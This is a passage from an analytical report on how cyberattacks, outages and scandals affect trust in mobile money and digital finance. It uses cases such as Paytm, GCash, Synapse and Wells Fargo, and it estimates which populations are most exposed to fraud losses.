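AI can also cause outages without an attack. As AI models find more software flaws, companies have to install more repairs, known as patches, and install them faster. A patch can break the system it was meant to protect, especially if nobody had time to test it. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press described a run of failures within a week at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and America's National Security Agency. The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, but the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

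That is one confirmed case, at an organisation very unlike a mobile money provider, but the mechanism is general. If one patch in 500 causes an outage, a provider that installs 50 patches a year should expect one such outage every ten years, and a provider that installs 500 should expect one every year. Small lenders may do worse, because testing a patch properly requires a spare copy of the system and staff who understand it.

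Leaving the flaw open could do much more harm than patching it. An outage caused by a patch usually leaves balances intact, and the provider can often undo the change within hours. The provider can also schedule the patch for a quiet night and tell customers in advance, which an attacker will not do. The head of Uganda's federation of small businesses told CIPESA's researchers that an early warning might have prevented some of the losses in January 2026. With a day's notice, a trader can withdraw enough cash to buy tomatoes the next morning.

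## Does a scandal at one provider damage trust in the others?

The harm a scandal does to digital financial inclusion depends on where customers go next. If they move to a rival, which economists call substitution, the provider loses customers but inclusion is unharmed. Contagion occurs when news about one provider makes people doubt the others too, and some return to cash. Both can happen at once.

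After a scandal, customers can switch providers more easily if they know of a rival that the scandal has not touched and can join it cheaply. Switching is easier in Tanzania, where many people already use several providers, than in Kenya, where one firm dominates. Distrust is more likely to spread when providers look alike to customers or depend on the same software and payment links. One shopkeeper may also be an agent for several mobile money wallets, so if she cheats people, they may come to distrust all of those wallets.

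### Mortgage borrowers after the Wells Fargo scandal

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. The scandal became national news in September 2016, when regulators fined the bank $185 million. *Trust as an Entry Barrier* (Yang, 2021) used it to test whether misconduct at one bank pushes borrowers towards fintech lenders, defined as non-banks that handle mortgage applications entirely online.

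Yang measured each county's exposure by Wells Fargo's share of local bank deposits in 2015, then compared how borrowers' choices changed after the scandal in more and less exposed counties. This method accounts for permanent differences between counties and for nationwide trends. The results would still be misleading if heavily exposed counties had already been moving towards fintech faster, but quarterly loan data show no such gap before the third quarter of 2016. Yang also repeated the test with JPMorgan Chase's local share and found no similar rise.

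A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (10.4 percentage points) raised the chance that a borrower chose a fintech lender by 0.12 percentage points, from an average of 7.6 percent, which Yang describes as a 2 percent increase. A UC Davis press release about the published version gives 4 percent, but for "non-bank lenders", which may not be the same measure. The effect is small either way. On the earlier estimate, the chance of choosing a fintech lender rose only about a third of a percentage point more in a county where Wells Fargo held 30 percent of deposits than in one where it held none.

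The same increase in exposure lowered the share of people who trusted banks by 3 points, from about 30 percent, while trust in big business did not fall. Banks that had no part in the scandal also lost about 0.2 points of the mortgage market, while fintech lenders gained 0.1 and other non-bank lenders gained 0.3. Since the shares must add up to 100 percent, Wells Fargo probably lost about 0.2 points, so roughly half of the business that left banks came from other banks.

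Distrust therefore spread among banks, and borrowers moved to a different kind of lender. This pattern is not very reassuring for mobile money, because someone who loses faith in one wallet may see other wallets as more of the same, and the alternative to wallets is cash.

Other differences may also keep the study's findings from applying to a country with one dominant wallet. Americans can choose among many lenders each time they take out a mortgage. A mobile money user who leaves the dominant provider needs an agent who serves the new one, and may pay more to send money to relatives who still use the old one. Wallet customers also risk losing money that the provider holds for them, whereas mortgage borrowers owe money to the lender.

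Yang found that bank deposits, a closer match for wallet balances, barely changed. The UC Davis release suggests that deposit insurance was the reason, since even angry customers had little cause to withdraw money that the government guaranteed. Where wallets have no such guarantee, a comparable scandal could cause more withdrawals.

People's reactions also depended on how much they had trusted banks beforehand. Republicans, who started with more trust, hardly changed their view, while the same exposure cut trust by 5 points among everyone else. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a scandal would do the most damage where trust is already low. But disadvantaged customers don't always react most. Black and Hispanic borrowers lost less trust than others and moved to fintech lenders less.

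A study of other products did not find the same effect. Okat, Paaso and Pursiainen (2025), in *Trust in Traditional Finance and Consumer Fintech Adoption*, ran two experiments and surveyed Dutch households. They found no consistent evidence that trust in banks affects interest in products such as cryptocurrencies, peer-to-peer loans and payment apps. They did find a weak effect for payment apps, which interested people more if they trusted banks more. This makes sense if people see the apps as an extension of their bank account, and it would mean that a bank scandal could slightly hurt payment apps instead of helping them.

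### Paytm's customers moved to other apps

Paytm ran one of India's best-known wallets through an associated company, Paytm Payments Bank. On 31 January 2024 India's central bank ordered that company to stop accepting deposits and wallet top-ups, citing persistent failures to follow rules on identity checks. The order took full effect on 15 March. Customers could still spend or withdraw the money they had.

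Paytm's monthly users still fell from 104 million in January to 80 million in April (Outlook Business, *How RBI Restrictions on Paytm Payments Bank Impacted Paytm's Q4 FY24 Results*). Purchases with its wallet fell from 247 million in December to 66 million in March (Outlook Business, *Paytm Payments Bank's Wallet Business Declining Rapidly Amidst Restrictions*).

Paytm customers could switch easily because Paytm was one of several apps on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment network, which transfers money directly between bank accounts. A customer could install a rival app and keep the same bank account. In February, before the Reserve Bank of India's order took full effect, the value of UPI payments fell 14 percent through Paytm but rose nearly 7 percent through PhonePe and almost 6 percent through Google Pay, according to NDTV's *Google Pay, PhonePe Gain Customers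 After RBI's Curbs On Paytm* (2024).

Paytm had been losing market share for years, so the order did not cause all of the decline. Its share of UPI payments fell from near 40 percent in 2018 and 2019 to about 11.8 percent by January 2024, according to Business Today (2024). Outlook Business' *Paytm's UPI Market Share Slides Amid RBI Scrutiny* puts the January figure at 13 percent and reports a fall to 8.1 percent by May. A drop of four or five points in four months is still much faster than the earlier decline.

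The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* show what happened to the whole market. Micro ATMs are small devices that shopkeepers use to pay out cash from customers' bank accounts, often in villages without a cash machine.

| Transactions in India | March 2023 | February 2024 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI payments | 8.65 billion | 12.10 billion | 13.44 billion |
| Wallet payments, all providers | 518 million | 521 million | 449 million |
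| Withdrawals from cash machines | 592 million | 517 million | 556 million |
| Withdrawals through micro ATMs | 108 million | 81 million | 106 million |

Average daily UPI use rose by about 4 percent in March, and there was no national rush to cash. Average daily ATM withdrawals rose by only 0.6 percent, and the month's total was lower than a year earlier. Withdrawals through micro ATMs jumped, but only to about their level of the previous March, so seasonal demand explains the jump better than the Paytm scandal does.

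These totals are still consistent with a small return to cash. A rise of 0.6 percent is about 3.5 million extra withdrawals in the month. If each withdrawal paid for ten small purchases, they would replace 35 million payments, almost half of the 72 million drop in wallet payments.

People with no other account were the most likely to be in that group. According to The Tribune, the central bank's governor said that 80 to 85 percent of Paytm wallets were linked to other banks, and told the remaining customers to arrange a link. It is unclear how many did. Customers who had a bank account lost a convenient app, but those with only the wallet had to open a new account or go back to cash.

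The Reserve Bank of India also worked to keep people paying digitally. In *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A* (2024), it asked the company that runs UPI to help move Paytm's UPI users to four or five other banks. Its stated reasons included avoiding disruption and reducing dependence on a single firm.

A year after the order, Paytm had not won back its customers. It had 72 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2025, down from 96 million a year earlier (Rediff, 2025). Meanwhile, UPI payments reached 18.3 billion in March 2025 (IANS, *UPI transaction volume up 13.5 pc in March*), 36 percent more than in March 2024.

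No depositor seems to have lost money. When the central bank cancelled Paytm Payments Bank's licence in April 2026, it said the bank could repay all its deposits (Rediff, *RBI Cancels Paytm Payments Bank Licence*, 2026). In November the central bank gave another Paytm company preliminary approval to issue wallets. But Paytm's president had already told analysts that wallets mattered less than they had three years before (Business Standard, *Paytm wallet likely to see revival following RBI's in-principle nod*, 2026).

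Paytm is therefore a clear case of customers switching to rivals under very favourable conditions. They had access to their money, several familiar rivals to choose from, a working payment network, and six weeks' notice.

### GCash returned the money quickly

Late on the night of 8 May 2023, transfers of a few thousand pesos each went from many users of GCash, the most popular wallet in the Philippines, to two accounts outside GCash. The total was about 37 million pesos ($660,000), according to Inquirer's *GCash foils P37-M hack try; seized funds to be returned to users* (2023). GCash spotted the pattern and put the transfers on hold. Its app was then unreachable until late the next morning, according to Inquirer's *Cybertheft hits GCash; P37-M transfers flagged*.

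The privacy regulator blamed phishing, in which thieves trick people into giving up their login details. Cueto reports in *GCash fiasco due to phishing* that the thieves worked through online gambling sites and affected more than 1,000 of GCash's 81 million accounts. The true number may be several times higher, since 37 million pesos spread over 1,000 accounts would be 37,000 pesos each, not a few thousand. Losses of 4,000 pesos each would mean about 9,000 victims, or roughly one user in 9,000.

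In November 2024, GCash users again reported missing money. Some said the app had repeatedly deducted 1,000 or 2,000 pesos ($17 to $34) from their accounts and sent it to people they didn't know. GCash blamed errors in reconciling its records and said it had repaid everyone within 24 hours, according to the Daily Tribune (2024). The central bank had not yet determined how many accounts were affected, but one of its officials saw a wider danger, telling reporters, "If you don't trust it, no one will use it" (Philstar, 2024).

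There is no good count of how many customers left GCash or moved to a rival after either incident. The closest market-wide evidence is Innovations for Poverty Action's 2025 survey of Filipino users. Few respondents had ever left a provider, and fraud was not the main reason among those who had. The survey missed people who had quit long before, but it gives no sign that distrust spread widely from one provider to others.

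The two GCash incidents are still weak evidence of what a larger theft would do, because both affected a tiny share of users, who soon got their money back. Most customers knew about the missing money only from the news, and could open the app and see that their own balance was correct.

### Synapse lost track of who owned the money

Several American financial apps relied on Synapse, a company most of their customers had probably never heard of. Partner banks held the customers' pooled money, and Synapse kept records of how much belonged to each person. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in May a dispute over those records cut customers off from their accounts.

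More than 100,000 people could not access about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than they owed customers. Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none had failed.

Little is known about where those customers went, or whether other people abandoned similar apps. National deposit figures are too large to reveal either. American bank deposits total around $18 trillion, so if every locked-out customer had withdrawn their whole balance in cash, the total would have fallen by less than 0.002 percent. Most Americans, unlike many mobile money users, can also return to an ordinary bank.

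As with Synapse, mobile money relies on a provider's records to show who owns pooled cash. An attacker who corrupted those records could lock customers out of their money without stealing any of it, because nobody could safely pay them until someone had worked out the right balances. If two apps used the same supplier, customers who had switched from one to the other would learn that switching had not protected them.

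### Data breaches make switching less useful

Evidence on what customers do after a data breach comes more from retailers than from payment firms. In a 2018 study in the *Journal of Marketing*, Ramkumar Janakiraman and two colleagues followed the customers of a retailer that announced a breach. Customers spent less, and some moved from the breached part of the business to unaffected parts. The most regular customers reacted least.

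A poor wallet user might react less than a shopper at first, because a breach doesn't change her balance and she may never hear of it. The harm comes later, if a scammer calls and uses the stolen records to gain her trust. She has no way to connect the call with the breach, and she may blame the provider whose name the caller used, even if the records came from somewhere else. Some of the damage from breaches would therefore show up in surveys as damage from fraud.

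If a customer switches to a rival after a breach, criminals still have her name, phone number and identity number. Scammers can call her about the new wallet as easily as the old one. If she keeps getting convincing calls after she switches, she could reasonably conclude that no wallet is safe.

### When every rival uses the same system

In 2024, Paytm's customers could move to PhonePe and Google Pay because UPI, the payment network behind all three apps, kept working. This was India's main protection, and an attack on a shared supplier or a national payment switch would remove it. UPI carried 81 percent of the country's digital payments by number that March. An attack that stopped it would have stopped all three apps at once, without the six weeks' notice that Paytm's customers had.

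Suppose 1,000 people use a wallet and 230 want to leave after an attack, matching the 23% fall in Paytm's monthly users. If nine in ten of them can move to a working rival, 23 go back to cash, but up to 230 could do so if every rival depends on the same failed payment switch. The real number would probably be lower, because many people whose employers and relatives pay them by phone would wait for the service to return.

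A shared failure also changes whom customers blame. If only one app fails, they can see that the fault lies with that app, but if all of them fail, they may decide that digital money itself is unreliable. Ghana's precautionary shutdown of online banking may have encouraged that impression.

Shared failures do not always cause lasting damage. Mobile money kept growing in Uganda after the Pegasus break-in, but customers' balances were intact. An attack that left balances wrong at every provider at once would be much more dangerous, and none of these cases comes close to that scale.

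## Which populations are most exposed?

When a shared system fails, customers cannot switch to a rival wallet, but some suffer far more than others. The most exposed are probably people whose only account is a mobile wallet, particularly if the SIM card is in someone else's name. This judgement combines several separate findings, because the published surveys do not single out this group. No group is worst off in every respect. In Uganda and Kenya, people in cities are more likely to lose money to fraud, while women and poorer people find it harder to cover an emergency.

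### Four factors multiplied together

Exposure here means the product of four factors:

exposure = reliance × chance of being hit × loss relative to income × share of losses never recovered

Reliance is the share, from 0 to 1, of a person's payments, savings and income that depends on a digital service and has no ready substitute. The chance of being hit is the probability that an incident costs the person money within a year. The third factor is the size of that loss as a share of a month's income, and the fourth is lack of recourse.

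Multiplying the factors gives a poor person with no account a score of zero, which is right for direct losses because there is no account to steal from. Adding the factors would give that person a high score, since they have little income and nobody to complain to.

Suppose a teacher in Kampala earns $300 a month and uses both a bank and a wallet, so her reliance on the wallet is 0.5. She has a 12 percent chance of losing money in a year, her typical loss is $45 (0.15 of her monthly income), and she never recovers 80 percent of what she loses. A farmer earns $60 a month and has only a wallet, so her reliance is 1. She has a 5 percent chance of losing money in a year, her typical loss is $15 (0.25 of her monthly income), and she never recovers 95 percent of what she loses. The teacher's exposure is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.7 percent, and the farmer's is 1 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.95, or 1.2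 percent. The farmer is more exposed, even though thieves succeed against the teacher more than twice as often and take three times as much.

Thieves choose whom to call, but an outage hits every customer of the provider at once, so the farmer loses the advantage of being a less attractive target. Her exposure then depends mostly on how much she relies on the service and how long she can manage without the money.

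### What a typical loss costs

The best figure on severity comes from Uganda, where Blackmon and colleagues found a median loss of $22 from the most recent successful theft, equal to 23 percent of the median household's monthly income in the survey areas.

The 23 percent figure is the typical victim's loss as a share of the typical household's income. City dwellers and better-educated Ugandans were more likely to report a loss, so the typical victim probably earns more than the typical household and lost less than 23 percent of her income. A poor victim who lost the same $22 would have lost a larger share.

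Some losses were also much larger than the median. Across the whole Ugandan sample, including people who lost nothing, the average loss was $5.54. Since 9 percent had lost money that year, this implies an average of about $62 per victim. The Kenyan average of $9.08 implies about $65 per victim, compared with a median of $19.

Multiplying these averages by the number of users, as Blackmon and colleagues do, gives annual losses of roughly $106 million in Uganda and $280 million in Kenya. Both estimates are probably too high because the samples contain too many city dwellers. Even so, they add up to about 80 percent of the losses INTERPOL recorded for all of Africa in 2025. Police figures must miss many small thefts, so INTERPOL's high average loss per victim is poor evidence that criminals leave poor people alone.

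The harm from a loss also depends on what a household can fall back on. About half of Ugandan users would struggle to find $52, a twentieth of the country's yearly income per head, within a month. On the equivalent test, 81 percent of Kenyans would struggle to find $100. In Tanzania, 67 percent would struggle to find $58, according to Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025*. Women and poorer people had more difficulty in both Uganda and Kenya.

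Borrowing can cover the gap, but the people who need it most have less access to it. The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* notes that women, poor adults and rural residents were less likely to borrow from formal lenders. Mobile loans are easier to get, and the share of Ugandan users who had taken one rose from 28 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2025. But among people with such debts, 31 percent in Uganda and 48 percent in Kenya had cut spending on food to repay them. A borrower who loses $22 the day before a repayment is due may have to cut spending further or default.

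### How the groups compare

The table shows what the evidence suggests about each group's exposure to fraud. Entries marked "Guess" are based on reasoning rather than a published figure.

| Group | Reliance | Chance of losing money | Loss relative to income | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults whose only account is mobile money | Highest | Unknown | Larger (guess) | Unknown |
| Women | Unclear | Similar to men's | Harder to absorb | Complain less, recover about as often |
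| Rural users | Higher (guess) | Lower in Uganda and Kenya | Harder to absorb in Kenya | More likely to recover money in Kenya |
| Poorer users | Higher (guess) | Lower in Uganda (guess) | Larger (guess) | Worse (guess) |
| Recipients of government payments | High if the state pays only by phone (guess) | Unknown | Larger (guess) | Through local officials in Bangladesh |
| New users | Low at first (guess) | Unknown | Unknown | Worse (guess) |
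| People using someone else's SIM | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Worse (guess) |

People whose only formal account is a mobile wallet rely on it most. The GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* reports that 18 percent of adults in low- and middle-income countries had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 3 percent a decade earlier. Of the 900 million adults who own a mobile wallet, 190 million, or about one in five, have no other formal account. They make up less than 4 percent of all adults in these countries.

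Evidence on whether rural users are more exposed to fraud is mixed. Rural Kenyans reported more fraud attempts than urban Kenyans, but were less likely to report a loss and more likely to recover lost money. Blackmon and colleagues do not explain why. In Bangladesh, a survey of 9,279 adults found almost no difference in fraud between rural and urban users or between men and women, according to Business Insider Bangladesh's *10% of MFS users fall victim to fraud*. Rural users are more vulnerable in an outage, since rural Kenyans already had more network problems.

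People who receive government payments may not be able to change provider if the state chose it for them. Thieves may also know which day the money arrives. *Gender & Consumer Protection Learning Agenda* (Perlik, Blackmon and Adams, 2025) describes a survey of Bangladeshi widows, pensioners and disabled people who received government payments, in which more than 60 percent said they would take a problem to their elected ward member. Ward members may be good at chasing missing pensions, but they are unlikely to stop a thief who can withdraw the cash within minutes.

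New users have had less time to learn to recognize scams, and there are many of them. Judging by the growth in ownership, about a third of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa who had a mobile money account in 2024 had opened it in the previous three years. But new users may also keep little money in their accounts and use them rarely, which gives thieves fewer opportunities. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

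Many people use a SIM card registered in someone else's name. In Uganda, 36 percent of users did, up from 28 percent in 2021, and in Tanzania 33 percent did. Kenya's share was only 10 percent and falling. If a thief takes over the number, the phone company will normally want to deal with the registered owner, who may be a cousin in another town or a shopkeeper who has since moved away.

Phone security is also weak. The World Bank found that only about half of phone owners in low- and middle-income economies lock their phones with a password. A thief who steals an unlocked phone still needs a secret code to use the wallet, but can read the messages that providers send. About a third of the Ugandan and Kenyan users who locked their phones had told someone else the password, usually a spouse or relative.

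People who need help using their account face a similar problem, since the helper may learn their code. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 29 percent of women need help to use their mobile money account, compared with 22 percent of men. Yet Perlik and colleagues found too little research to show whether sharing a device makes fraud more likely. Most of the risk may come from people the user knows. In Uganda, 4 percent of users said a spouse or another household decision maker had accessed their account without permission.

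### Women, and women who run businesses

Women are not clearly more likely than men to encounter fraud or lose money to it. In *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams*, Women's World Banking acknowledges that the Global Findex found no gender difference worldwide but argues that national surveys do find one, citing Côte d'Ivoire, where 16 percent of women and 12 percent of men lost money to a scam. Perlik and colleagues include that finding alongside one from Senegal that points the other way. Among users there who had run into any problem, 28 percent of women and 35 percent of men had lost money.

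Fraudsters target men slightly more often than women, possibly because men use their phones more. In Uganda, 56 percent of men and 54 percent of women had ever heard from a stranger who wanted their account details, and in Kenya the shares were 75 and 73 percent. In a Kenyan test of people's ability to spot scam messages, women scored 3 percentage points lower than men, a difference of about 0.2 messages out of six.

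The more consistent difference is that women seek help less often than men. In Kenya, 49 percent of women took their biggest problem to a provider, mobile money agent or regulator, compared with 54 percent of men. The gap was wider in Côte d'Ivoire, where 27 percent of women and 37 percent of men did so. Ugandan women held 45 percent of phone subscriptions but made 35 percent of complaints. Women who do complain seem to succeed about as often as men, so the obstacle comes before the complaint. Distance may be part of the obstacle. In Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda, women spent 34 to 50 percent more time than men on transactions, mainly because they had to travel further to a mobile money agent.

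Women who run businesses have more to lose. CARE's *Building Financial Resilience Against Digital Risk* (2026) reports on 1,017 women in Pakistan, Peru and Vietnam who took part in the charity's business programme.

| | Pakistan | Peru | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women surveyed | 459 | 365 | 193 |
| Met a digital scam in the past year | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Took no steps against digital threats | 37% | 24% | 31% |
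| Reserves would last less than one month | 31% | 48% | 23% |
| Reserves would last three months or more | 28% | 14% | 59% |

The Vietnamese owners encountered the most scams but had the largest reserves. If scams and thin reserves are unrelated, the Peruvian owners were the most likely to have both, at about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent of the Vietnamese and 4 percent of the Pakistanis. In every country, about half the women either would not know how to recover an account or did not say that they would know.

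Women who had encountered a scam used between 0.7 and 1.2 more digital tools, on average, than women who had not. This is consistent with the idea that each new channel gives scammers another way to reach them. It could also mean that women with bigger businesses use more tools and attract more scammers.

CARE concludes that a single fraud threatens the business for owners with less than a month of reserves. This goes further than its data, because the brief does not report how much owners lost. A business with three weeks of reserves can survive the theft of one day's takings but may not survive the theft of its working capital, and CARE does not report how often the larger theft happened. The women in CARE's data are also better off than most mobile money users, since each had at least one employee and had been in business for two years. A market trader working alone probably has less to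 fall back on.

Most earlier research on women and fraud examined what kept women out of digital finance. *The Hidden Cost of Digitization for Women Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes how CARE and IPA pooled their surveys to study women who already use it. In IPA's Ugandan results, men and women were about equally likely to report a fraud attempt, but women were more often targeted several times a month, and women who lost money were more likely to suffer distress.

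### Small lenders and mobile money agents

Customers are also exposed to their provider's weaknesses. A small lender has fewer defences than a large bank, and the harm a break-in does to its customers depends on whether they save or borrow there. Someone with savings in a village cooperative could lose them if the cooperative fails and no insurance covers them. Someone who borrows from a lender that takes no deposits has no savings there to lose, but the lender could lose its records and ask her to repay a loan twice, or be unable to pay out her next loan in time for planting.

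Borrowers can protect themselves a little by keeping paper receipts. Savers have few such options, and many choose a cooperative because no bank operates nearby. They therefore rely heavily on their provider, even if it is an unlikely target.

Mobile money agents face a risk that their customers don't, because theft can leave them unable to process transactions. Each agent works with her own money, known as float, which she splits between cash in a drawer and a balance in her mobile wallet. When a customer deposits $20, she takes the cash and sends $20 from her balance. For a withdrawal, she does the reverse. She can't accept deposits if a scammer empties her wallet, or pay withdrawals if a robber empties the drawer.

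Suppose a mobile money agent has $300 of float, half in her mobile wallet and half in cash, and earns $15 a week in commission. A scammer who takes the $150 in her wallet costs her ten weeks' earnings. Customers' next few withdrawals will refill the wallet but use up her cash, so she has to serve the same village with half the money. Her customers then have to walk farther to another kiosk or withdraw less.

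Business owners who accept digital payments can be cheated with fake proof of payment. One in Pakistan told CARE that customers had sent her edited screenshots of payments that never arrived. The same trick would work on a mobile money agent who hands over cash without checking her own balance, and AI image tools make such screenshots easier to fake.

There is less evidence on mobile money agents' losses than on customers'. The ranking below leaves agents out because IPA interviewed customers. IPA's Ugandan survey suggests that many agents' businesses are fragile. Of the 69 percent of users who had stopped going to a particular agent, over a third said the agent had gone out of business, for whatever reason. Agents can also steal from customers. In Accion's *Empowering women against digital fraud*, a West African woman describes an agent who took her cash deposit and never sent it to her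 bank account.

### Ranking four countries

IPA asked similar questions in several countries, which allows a rough ranking of exposure to fraud. The figures for the chance and size of losses in Bangladesh come from IPA's *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Bangladesh 2025* (2025). An asterisk marks a figure that depends on a guess.

| Country | Reliance: do not use mobile banking | Lost money to fraud in a year | Median loss as share of a month's average income | Losses never recovered | Score (Uganda = 100) |
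|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 83% | 9% | 25% | 95% | 100 |
| Tanzania | 84% | 6% | 25% | 87% | 62 |
| Kenya | 60% | 14% | 11% | 82% | 43 |
| Bangladesh | 80%* | 6% | 7%* | 85%* | 16 |

Uganda's inputs show how the columns work. Only 17 percent of its users had mobile banking, so 83 percent did not. That overstates reliance, because some of the 83 percent have a bank account that they don't use by phone. The median loss was $22, or 25 percent of the country's average monthly income per head of about $87. Only 27 percent of people who lost money sought help, and only 20 percent of those got any of it back, so 5 percent recovered something and 95 percent recovered nothing. The 95 percent figure covers wrong fees and other problems as well as fraud.

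For Bangladesh, the guesses are an average income of $2,800 a year, 80 percent without mobile banking, and a one-in-three chance that a complaint recovers some money. The 44 percent share who seek help comes from an earlier IPA survey there.

Different weights change some of the order. In a multiplied score, counting a factor twice means multiplying by it twice.

| Change | Uganda | Tanzania | Kenya | Bangladesh |
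|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 100 | 62 | 43 | 16 |
| Chance of loss counts twice | 100 | 41 | 66 | 11 |
| Relative loss counts twice | 100 | 62 | 19 | 5 |
| Relative loss left out | 100 | 62 | 97 | 57 |
| Reliance left out | 100 | 61 | 59 | 17 |
| Reliance measured by wages paid by phone | 100 | 41 | 129 | No figure |

Uganda ranks first in all but one version of the ranking. Tanzania and Kenya swap places depending on whether frequent small losses count more than rarer large ones. Bangladesh ranks last in every version that includes it. With equal weights, it would still rank last even if everyone there lacked mobile banking and nobody recovered any money.

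How exposed Kenya looks depends on how reliance is measured. Among people who worked for an employer, 59 percent of Kenyans had received wages by phone, compared with 27 percent of Ugandans and 18 percent of Tanzanians. Wages are a narrow measure because most respondents worked for themselves, but customers of Kenya's dominant provider also have few other providers to switch to. Although Kenyans are more likely to have a bank to fall back on, they also have more to lose if phone payments fail.

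The ranking is also subject to sampling error, since Uganda's 9 percent represents about 90 respondents and Tanzania's 6 percent about 60. If the true shares were 7 percent in Uganda and 7.5 percent in Tanzania, the two countries would be nearly level. The ranking is precise enough to show that Ugandans probably face more harm from fraud than Bangladeshis, but not to tell whether Tanzanians face more than Kenyans.

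In Uganda, nine users in a hundred lose about a week's income to fraud each year without recovering it, and the rest lose nothing. Averaged over all users, the loss is about 2 percent of a month's income, which makes fraud look more tolerable than it is for the people who lose money.

### Do small balances protect the poorest?

The very poor are arguably less exposed, because they have little to steal and many have no account. Accion's *World Bank's Global Findex 2025 shows progress on financial inclusion* puts the number of people with no account or an inactive one at 1.6 billion, increasingly in hard-to-reach rural areas. A cyberattack cannot take money directly from most of them.

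The objection is also partly right about poor people who have accounts. In Uganda, better-off users reported more fraud attempts. But in Kenya, where mobile money is far more widespread, poverty made no significant difference. *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?* (Routh and Toh, 2025) finds that financially vulnerable people in the United States are more likely to experience fraud and to lose money. Different surveys from three countries do not establish a trend, but they fit the idea that poverty protects people mainly by keeping them out of the financial system, and that this protection fades as they join it.

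Poor users can also be robbed less often than richer ones and still be as exposed, because each loss can take a larger share of their income. If thieves succeed half as often against a poor user but take twice as large a share of her income, she loses the same share on average as her richer neighbour. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber resilience must focus on marginalized individuals not just institutions* (2023) similarly argues that vulnerable people bear a small part of total losses but suffer badly from losing a day's or a week's wages. Kenya's median loss of $19 is about three and a half days of the country's average income per head, and more days' income for anyone poorer.

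A thief who has a customer's code may be able to take out a mobile loan in her name even if her wallet is empty, leaving her with a debt and a default on her record.

A small balance does not protect people from the effects of an outage. A woman with $3 in her digital wallet and no cash at home cannot buy supper while the service is down. An outage can also harm people without an account, such as a widow who relies on a neighbour's wallet to receive money from her son.

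## How has lost trust recovered in past cases?

Lost trust has sometimes recovered quickly and sometimes taken many years, and households lose more the longer they stay with cash. People who had lived through a national banking crisis were still avoiding banks years later, even after moving to another country. In Uganda, by contrast, people made a record number of mobile money transactions in the same quarter as the Pegasus break-in. Recovery seems to depend heavily on whether people got their money back, although no study has compared these cases directly.

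### After a banking crisis

The best evidence on slow recovery comes from immigrants. *Banking Crises and Investor Confidence* (Osili and Paulson, 2009) used a 1996 survey that included 3,609 adults from 80 countries who had moved to the United States after 1975. It compared people who had left a country before a banking crisis with people from the same country who had lived through it. El Salvador had a crisis in 1989, for example, so a Salvadoran who arrived in 1985 missed it, while one who arrived in 1992 did not. Both could use the same American banks, which the crisis in El Salvador had not made any less safe.

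Immigrants to the United States who had lived through a crisis were 11 percentage points less likely than other immigrants to have a checking account, the ordinary American account for everyday payments. That gap is large, since only 42 percent of all the immigrants had one. It was 18 points among those who had arrived in the past three years and 9 points among the rest. On average it narrowed by 0.8 points with each year in the United States, so it would close after about 21 years.

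That figure is rough. The crisis records start in 1975 and the survey took place in 1996, so nobody in the sample could have spent more than 21 years in America after a recorded crisis, and few can have spent close to that. The estimate also assumes that the gap shrinks by the same amount every year. Each year gave people more distance from the crisis and more experience of American banks, and the two effects cannot be separated in the data.

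Immigrants who had lived through a crisis also tended to be recent arrivals, who may use banks less for other reasons. To check this, Osili and Paulson gave each crisis country a random crisis year and repeated the comparison 500 times. The invented crises had an average effect of about 1 point, so recent arrival alone does not explain the pattern. However, the effect of the real crises shrank by about 30 percent when they accounted for years spent in the United States. The published version, *Crises and confidence* (2014), still reports an effect of 11 points, but one nearer 8 points is also plausible.

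The damage varied widely with what people had at stake. Where a government had insured deposits before the crisis, immigrants who had lived through it were nearly as likely to have a US bank account as those who had left earlier. Insurance that a government introduced afterwards made no difference. The effect of living through a crisis was much larger for people who had not finished high school, and it largely disappeared among those with a college degree. Most poor wallet users have more in common with those who had not finished high school.

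Hearing about a banking crisis did not measurably reduce people's use of banks. People who were already in America when their home country's banks failed used banks as much as anyone else, and so did people from neighbouring countries. If people react the same way to attacks on wallets, news of an attack abroad should do little lasting damage to wallet use. The study counts everyone who lived in a crisis country as exposed, including people who lost nothing, so the effect on those who did lose money is probably larger than the average.

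In Europe, too, memories of bank failures have continued to affect how people save. Stix (2013), in *Why do people save in cash?*, used surveys from ten central, eastern and south-eastern European countries to study why households keep so much of their savings in cash at home. Distrust of banks, memories of past banking crises and weak tax enforcement were all important. Whether people had a bank account explained only part of the preference for cash. Some people with accounts therefore still kept their savings at home, much like a wallet user who withdraws everything on payday.

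Stix's result does not give a recovery time, and memories of a crisis are hard to interpret because people who distrust banks for other reasons may recall one more readily. For a dated case from the region, Osili and Paulson cite a 2008 survey of Bulgarians. Twelve years after the 1996 banking crisis, people who had lost money in it thought another period of instability significantly more likely than similar people who had not.

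### Do Mexico's old crises explain its low use of banks?

At the end of the April 2026 webinar on AI and financial inclusion, the moderator, Tim Ogden, warned about how long trust takes to return. He said that low use of bank accounts in Mexico today goes back to the bank crises of the 1970s, and that a broken financial system can take a decade or more to fix, according to the Financial Access Initiative's account of the webinar. The account gives no evidence for the claim about Mexico.

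Mexico devalued the peso in 1976, but personal experience of that decade cannot explain why younger Mexicans avoid banks, because anyone old enough to have held an account then was about 65 or older by 2026. The events that hurt bank customers most came later. In 1982 the government nationalised the banks and converted dollar deposits into pesos at a poor rate, and a second crisis followed in 1994 and 1995.

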